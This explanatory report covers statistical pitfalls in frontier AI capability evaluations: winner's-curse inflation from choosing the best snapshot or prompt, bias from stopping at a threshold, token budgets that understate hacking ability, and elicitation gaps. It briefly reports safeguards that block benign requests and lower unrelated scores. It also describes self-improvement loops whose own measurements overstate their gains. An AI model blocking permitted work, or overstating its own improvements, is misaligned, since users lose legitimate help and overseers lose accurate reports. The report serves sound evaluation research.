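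Xu and colleagues checked the method on 14 benchmarks. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times, picked the top model on one half, and scored it on the other. The average gap between its two scores was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The bias would be smaller on a full leaderboard, because halving the number of tasks makes it about 1.4 times as large. In a simulation based on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction cut the average overstatement of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21.

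On the real SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, the correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this correction. The corrections were larger, at 3.1 and 3.9 points, on two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each.

This method would suit a developer choosing the highest-scoring of several snapshots. It uses each snapshot's result on every task, which the developer already has, and accounts for similar models' tendency to pass and fail the same tasks. Xu and colleagues warn that it can leave some bias or correct too much when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise. They designed it for rankings, so it doesn't directly correct the score of the first snapshot to cross a threshold.

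*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the related practice of trying many prompts on a model and reporting the best score. Its method, SIREN, takes a shortlist of prompts and a separate set of questions. It repeatedly splits the questions in half, uses one half to weight the prompts, and scores the weighted mix on the other half.

The researchers tested eleven models on mathematics and law questions, using two ways of searching for prompts and four computing budgets. Reporting the highest score gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's averages ranged from 0.20 points below it to 0.08 above. They also used each method to judge whether searching for prompts had beaten the default prompt. The highest score gave the right answer in 109 of 176 cases, and SIREN did in 167.

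The comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value follows SIREN's own weighting rule. That rule gives a prompt that scores ten percentage points higher than another only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to the average score of the whole shortlist. Part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points is therefore the real advantage of the best prompt.

Another method in the same experiments gives a better idea of how much was luck. It picks the single best prompt on half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages over repeated splits. The highest score exceeded this average by 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of subject and search method. Picking one winner is also closer to the situation in safety tests, because developers release one snapshot rather than a weighted mix.

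### Testing the selected snapshot again

The simplest remedy is to load the saved snapshot and test it on new tasks, as a tester can also do after stopping a task set early. In the invented example, the third snapshot's scores on new tasks would average 48, its true score.

If the developer releases a later snapshot, it also needs to test that snapshot, because that is the model people will use. Selection among earlier snapshots doesn't inflate the later one's score. Most of the published scores for Opus 4 avoid this bias for the same reason, provided that Anthropic didn't choose the final version because of its results on the same tests.

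A developer might go further and declare a crossing only if the snapshot scores at least 50 on both tests. In the invented case, this cuts the chance of an early declaration from 43% to 13%, but it also cuts the chance of detecting the fourth snapshot, which is above the line, from 66% to 43%. The bias also returns if the developer publishes a second score only when it confirms the first. For the third snapshot, those second scores would average 53.3 again.

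### The costs of an error in each direction

For safeguards, it is safer for an alarm to go off too early than too late. A developer that wants more caution can act at a score below the capability threshold, as Google does with its alert thresholds. In the next table, the capability threshold stays at 50 while the score that triggers the alarm changes.

| Score that sets off the alarm | Alarm while the true score is below 50 | No alarm after four snapshots | Average excess if the third snapshot sets it off |
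|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 87% | 1% | +2.3 |
| 50 | 43% | 20% | +5.3 |
| 55 | 9% | 66% | +9.3 |

Per hundred training runs, lowering the alarm from 50 to 45 adds about 43 early alarms and prevents about 18 cases in which the fourth snapshot has no safeguards. The change is worthwhile if a missed crossing is more than about 2.3 times as bad as an early alarm. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, many people would put the ratio much higher.

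Early alarms still have drawbacks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. If a lucky score had made a model seem to reach that level before the protections were ready, Anthropic could have faced a costly and needless pause. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026.

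Safeguards also affect ordinary users. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said that its conservative safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because that model was better at hacking, and it acknowledges that this still blocks some benign uses. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. These safeguards may well be justified, but if safeguards were adopted after a false alarm, users would face similar disruption without the intended benefit.

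An inflated score can also make people less cautious later. Suppose a developer reports 53.3 for the third snapshot and then accurately measures the fourth at 52. The model appears to have got slightly worse, even though its true score rose from 48 to 52. A safety team that trusted both figures might conclude that progress had stalled and wait longer before the next test.

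## Token budgets: when a stopped evaluation understates what a model can do

So far, a model's "true score" has meant its score with a fixed set of prompts, tools and token budget. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and a token budget limits how much a model can read and write during one attempt. If a model runs out of tokens halfway through a hacking exercise, the tester records a failure, even if a longer run would have succeeded.

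A token budget is also a stopping rule, but it ends a single attempt, not a whole set of tasks. It cuts off only attempts that haven't succeeded yet, so it can turn an eventual success into a failure but never the reverse. A score can therefore accurately measure how often a model succeeds within two million tokens and still be far below what the model would achieve with fifty million.

### How much scores rise with a larger budget

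McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this gap at AISI. They used twelve models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, and seven benchmarks, though no benchmark covered all twelve. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. For the other two benchmarks, they reused AISI's earlier results on 71 short hacking challenges and on The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt.

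The set-up was deliberately simple. When an attempt grew too long for the model to process at once, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. On the five main benchmarks, it could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, it learned whether each answer was correct.

The next table compares scores at the budgets other testers usually allow with scores at the study's own limits.

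| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 points |
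| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points |

The two large gains have margins of error of more than ten points either way, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve tasks. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the starting budget was already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports an improvement of about 25% on software tasks by 10 million. HealthBench scores barely rose even from a tiny starting budget, so some tests do plateau early.

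Performance on hacking tests didn't level off so soon. All ten models that took the short challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. About 8% of those tasks needed at least 10 million, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. AISI found that the number of tokens a task requires rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those may be the ones a safety team cares about most.

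The scoring was generous, though, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. A larger budget could therefore never lower the score. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from a larger budget was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out whether an attack worked, so the higher figure may be more relevant to hacking than to tasks such as planning a laboratory experiment.

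Extra tokens don't always improve results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that higher spending raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but not reliably on a test of investigating attacks. There, the extra money often paid for more searches after the model had already missed the key clue. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied AI agents that train other models. More tokens helped on easier tasks, but on harder ones the agents mostly refined their initial strategy, even when the task required a different one.

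### Why newer models lose more

Newer models generally scored higher at the largest budgets, although the pattern was weak on SWE-Bench Pro and almost absent on HealthBench. They solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the hacking challenges, they also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens. On tests like these, a small fixed budget therefore understates newer models' ability more than older models'.

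AISI calculated how the token budget affects the 80% time horizon, a common measure of progress. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on the short hacking challenges, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The upward trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A fixed token budget therefore makes progress look slower than it is, whereas stopping at a crossing made it look faster in the invented example of the four snapshots.

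The newest model in the study, Claude Mythos Preview, dates from April 2026, so a small token budget may even further understate what stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra can do.

### Which quantity a threshold concerns

The study's results separate the average score under the set-up tested from the score the model could reach with full elicitation. Tokens account for only part of the difference. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the instances of a common type of software flaw. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

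A capability threshold usually concerns the second estimand, because the threshold describes what people could do with the model. The Frontier Model Forum says developers need to know what different attackers could get from a model, "not just what the model demonstrates under standard conditions". METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, likewise aims in its elicitation guidelines for a score that reflects everything people could likely get from the model with a plausible amount of further work.

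The average under a standard set-up is still useful for comparing models, as long as they all get the same token budget. Readers often can't check this. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources of evaluation results and found that 42 didn't disclose a token budget.

The second estimand is harder to define. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that there is always some way to improve a model's performance, so testers have no clear point at which to stop. A government agency and a student with a hundred dollars would get different scores from the same model.

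### One report, two errors

Suppose the capability threshold is a pass rate of 50%. The tester plans to run up to 200 tasks but will stop after the first 100 if the model passes at least 50. With the token budget and tools used in the test, the model's true pass rate is 48%. The test stops early in about 38% of runs, and the average score in those runs is 53%. If the tester gets and reports a score of 53%, that overstates the model's pass rate under the test's conditions but understates the 62% it would reach with more tokens and better tools.

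The reported 53% is 5 points above the pass rate under the set-up tested and 9 points below what the model could reach.

Stopping once the score crosses the threshold contributes to both errors. The tester runs no more tasks, so the good luck stays in the score. The tester also has little reason to keep improving the set-up, so the elicitation stays unfinished. In this case the declared crossing is wrong for the set-up tested, but correct for the ability the threshold is about.

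Larger batches would reduce only the first error. With a first batch of 1,000 tasks and the same 50% boundary, evaluations that stopped early would have an average score of 50.7%, which is 2.7 points above the first estimand and 11.3 points below the second.

The estimators from the MUSEC trial have the same limitation. The next table shows some of them applied to the 53% report, along with a fresh batch of tasks under the original set-up.

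| Method | Estimate | Error for the set-up tested (48%) | Error for full elicitation (62%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive estimate | 53% | +5 | −9 |
| UMVUE | 53% | +5 | −9 |
| Whitehead's bias-adjusted | 52.1% | +4.1 | −9.9 |
| Conditional maximum likelihood | 48% | 0 | −14 |
| Fresh batch, same set-up (average) | 48% | 0 | −14 |

Conditional maximum likelihood does so well here only because the tester happened to get the average score for an early stop. If the model had passed exactly 50 tasks, the estimate would have been 0%.

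These methods use the passes, the failures and the stopping rule. All the results come from the original set-up, where a failure for lack of tokens is recorded the same way as a failure for lack of skill. No formula based on those results can tell the two apart, and running more tasks with the same budget would only measure the 48% more precisely.

A successful correction for early stopping can therefore increase the error of someone who takes the score for the model's ceiling. Their estimate is 9 points too low before the correction and 14 points too low after it. The corrected score is also below the threshold, so a safety team that read "48%, adjusted for early stopping" might remove safeguards from a model that can reach 62%.

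Closing a gap of 14 points wouldn't necessarily take enormous resources. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates on hacking tasks rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. AISI's example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At that rate, gaining 14 points would take about six times as many tokens. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

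But a tester with a fixed amount of computing has to choose which error to reduce. If every attempt used its full budget, 250 million tokens would allow 100 attempts of 2.5 million tokens each or five of 50 million. For a model that succeeds half the time, the typical chance error is 5 percentage points with 100 attempts and 22 with five. In practice the tradeoff is less severe, because successful attempts often end early. Tools like optstop can help too, because the tester can use the tokens they save for longer runs. AISI presents the tool as a way to save computing without weakening elicitation.

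A tester who records how many tokens each success took in one long run can also calculate the success rate at any smaller budget, which is the share of attempts that had succeeded by that point. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the final score underestimates the model's ceiling by an unknown amount.

### When elicitation pushes the score too high

Fuller elicitation can also lead to an overestimate. A tester might try ten combinations of prompts and tools on the same 100 tasks and report the best score. If all ten have a true pass rate of 62% and their chance errors are independent, the best score will average about 69%. This is the same winner's curse that comes from picking the best of several snapshots. The excess would be smaller if the combinations shared some of their chance errors.

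The overstatement can be large when the search uses few test questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines automated loops that propose changes to a system and test them to decide which to keep. After 19 rounds, the loops' own measurements overstated the improvement by an average of 10.8 points with the smallest sets of questions and 1.8 points with the largest. A statistical correction removed most of the average bias, but with 16 questions, the corrected estimates could still be off by several points in either direction in particular settings.

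Repairing a faulty test can have a similar effect. METR advises testers to fix failures that have nothing to do with ability, such as a crash or a badly formatted prompt, and then rerun the task or count it as a success. This is reasonable when the fault caused the failure. But suppose a tester reruns a fifth of the failures for faults that made no difference. A model with a true pass rate of 48% would then score 53% on average, because only failures are rerun.

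So an estimate of the ceiling also needs a test on new tasks. METR recommends improving the set-up on one group of tasks and scoring it on another. A much higher score on the first group suggests that the improvements fit those tasks too closely. In the example, the tester would choose one of the ten set-ups, freeze it and run it on new tasks, where its score would average 62%. The new tasks need the same large token budget, or the score would again understate what the model can do.

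That 62% is still a lower bound, because an eleventh set-up might score higher. METR suggests asking a second team to try to raise the score substantially. The Frontier Model Forum recommends allowing for better techniques, or treating a result as valid for only a limited time, because people often find new ways to improve a model's performance soon after its release.
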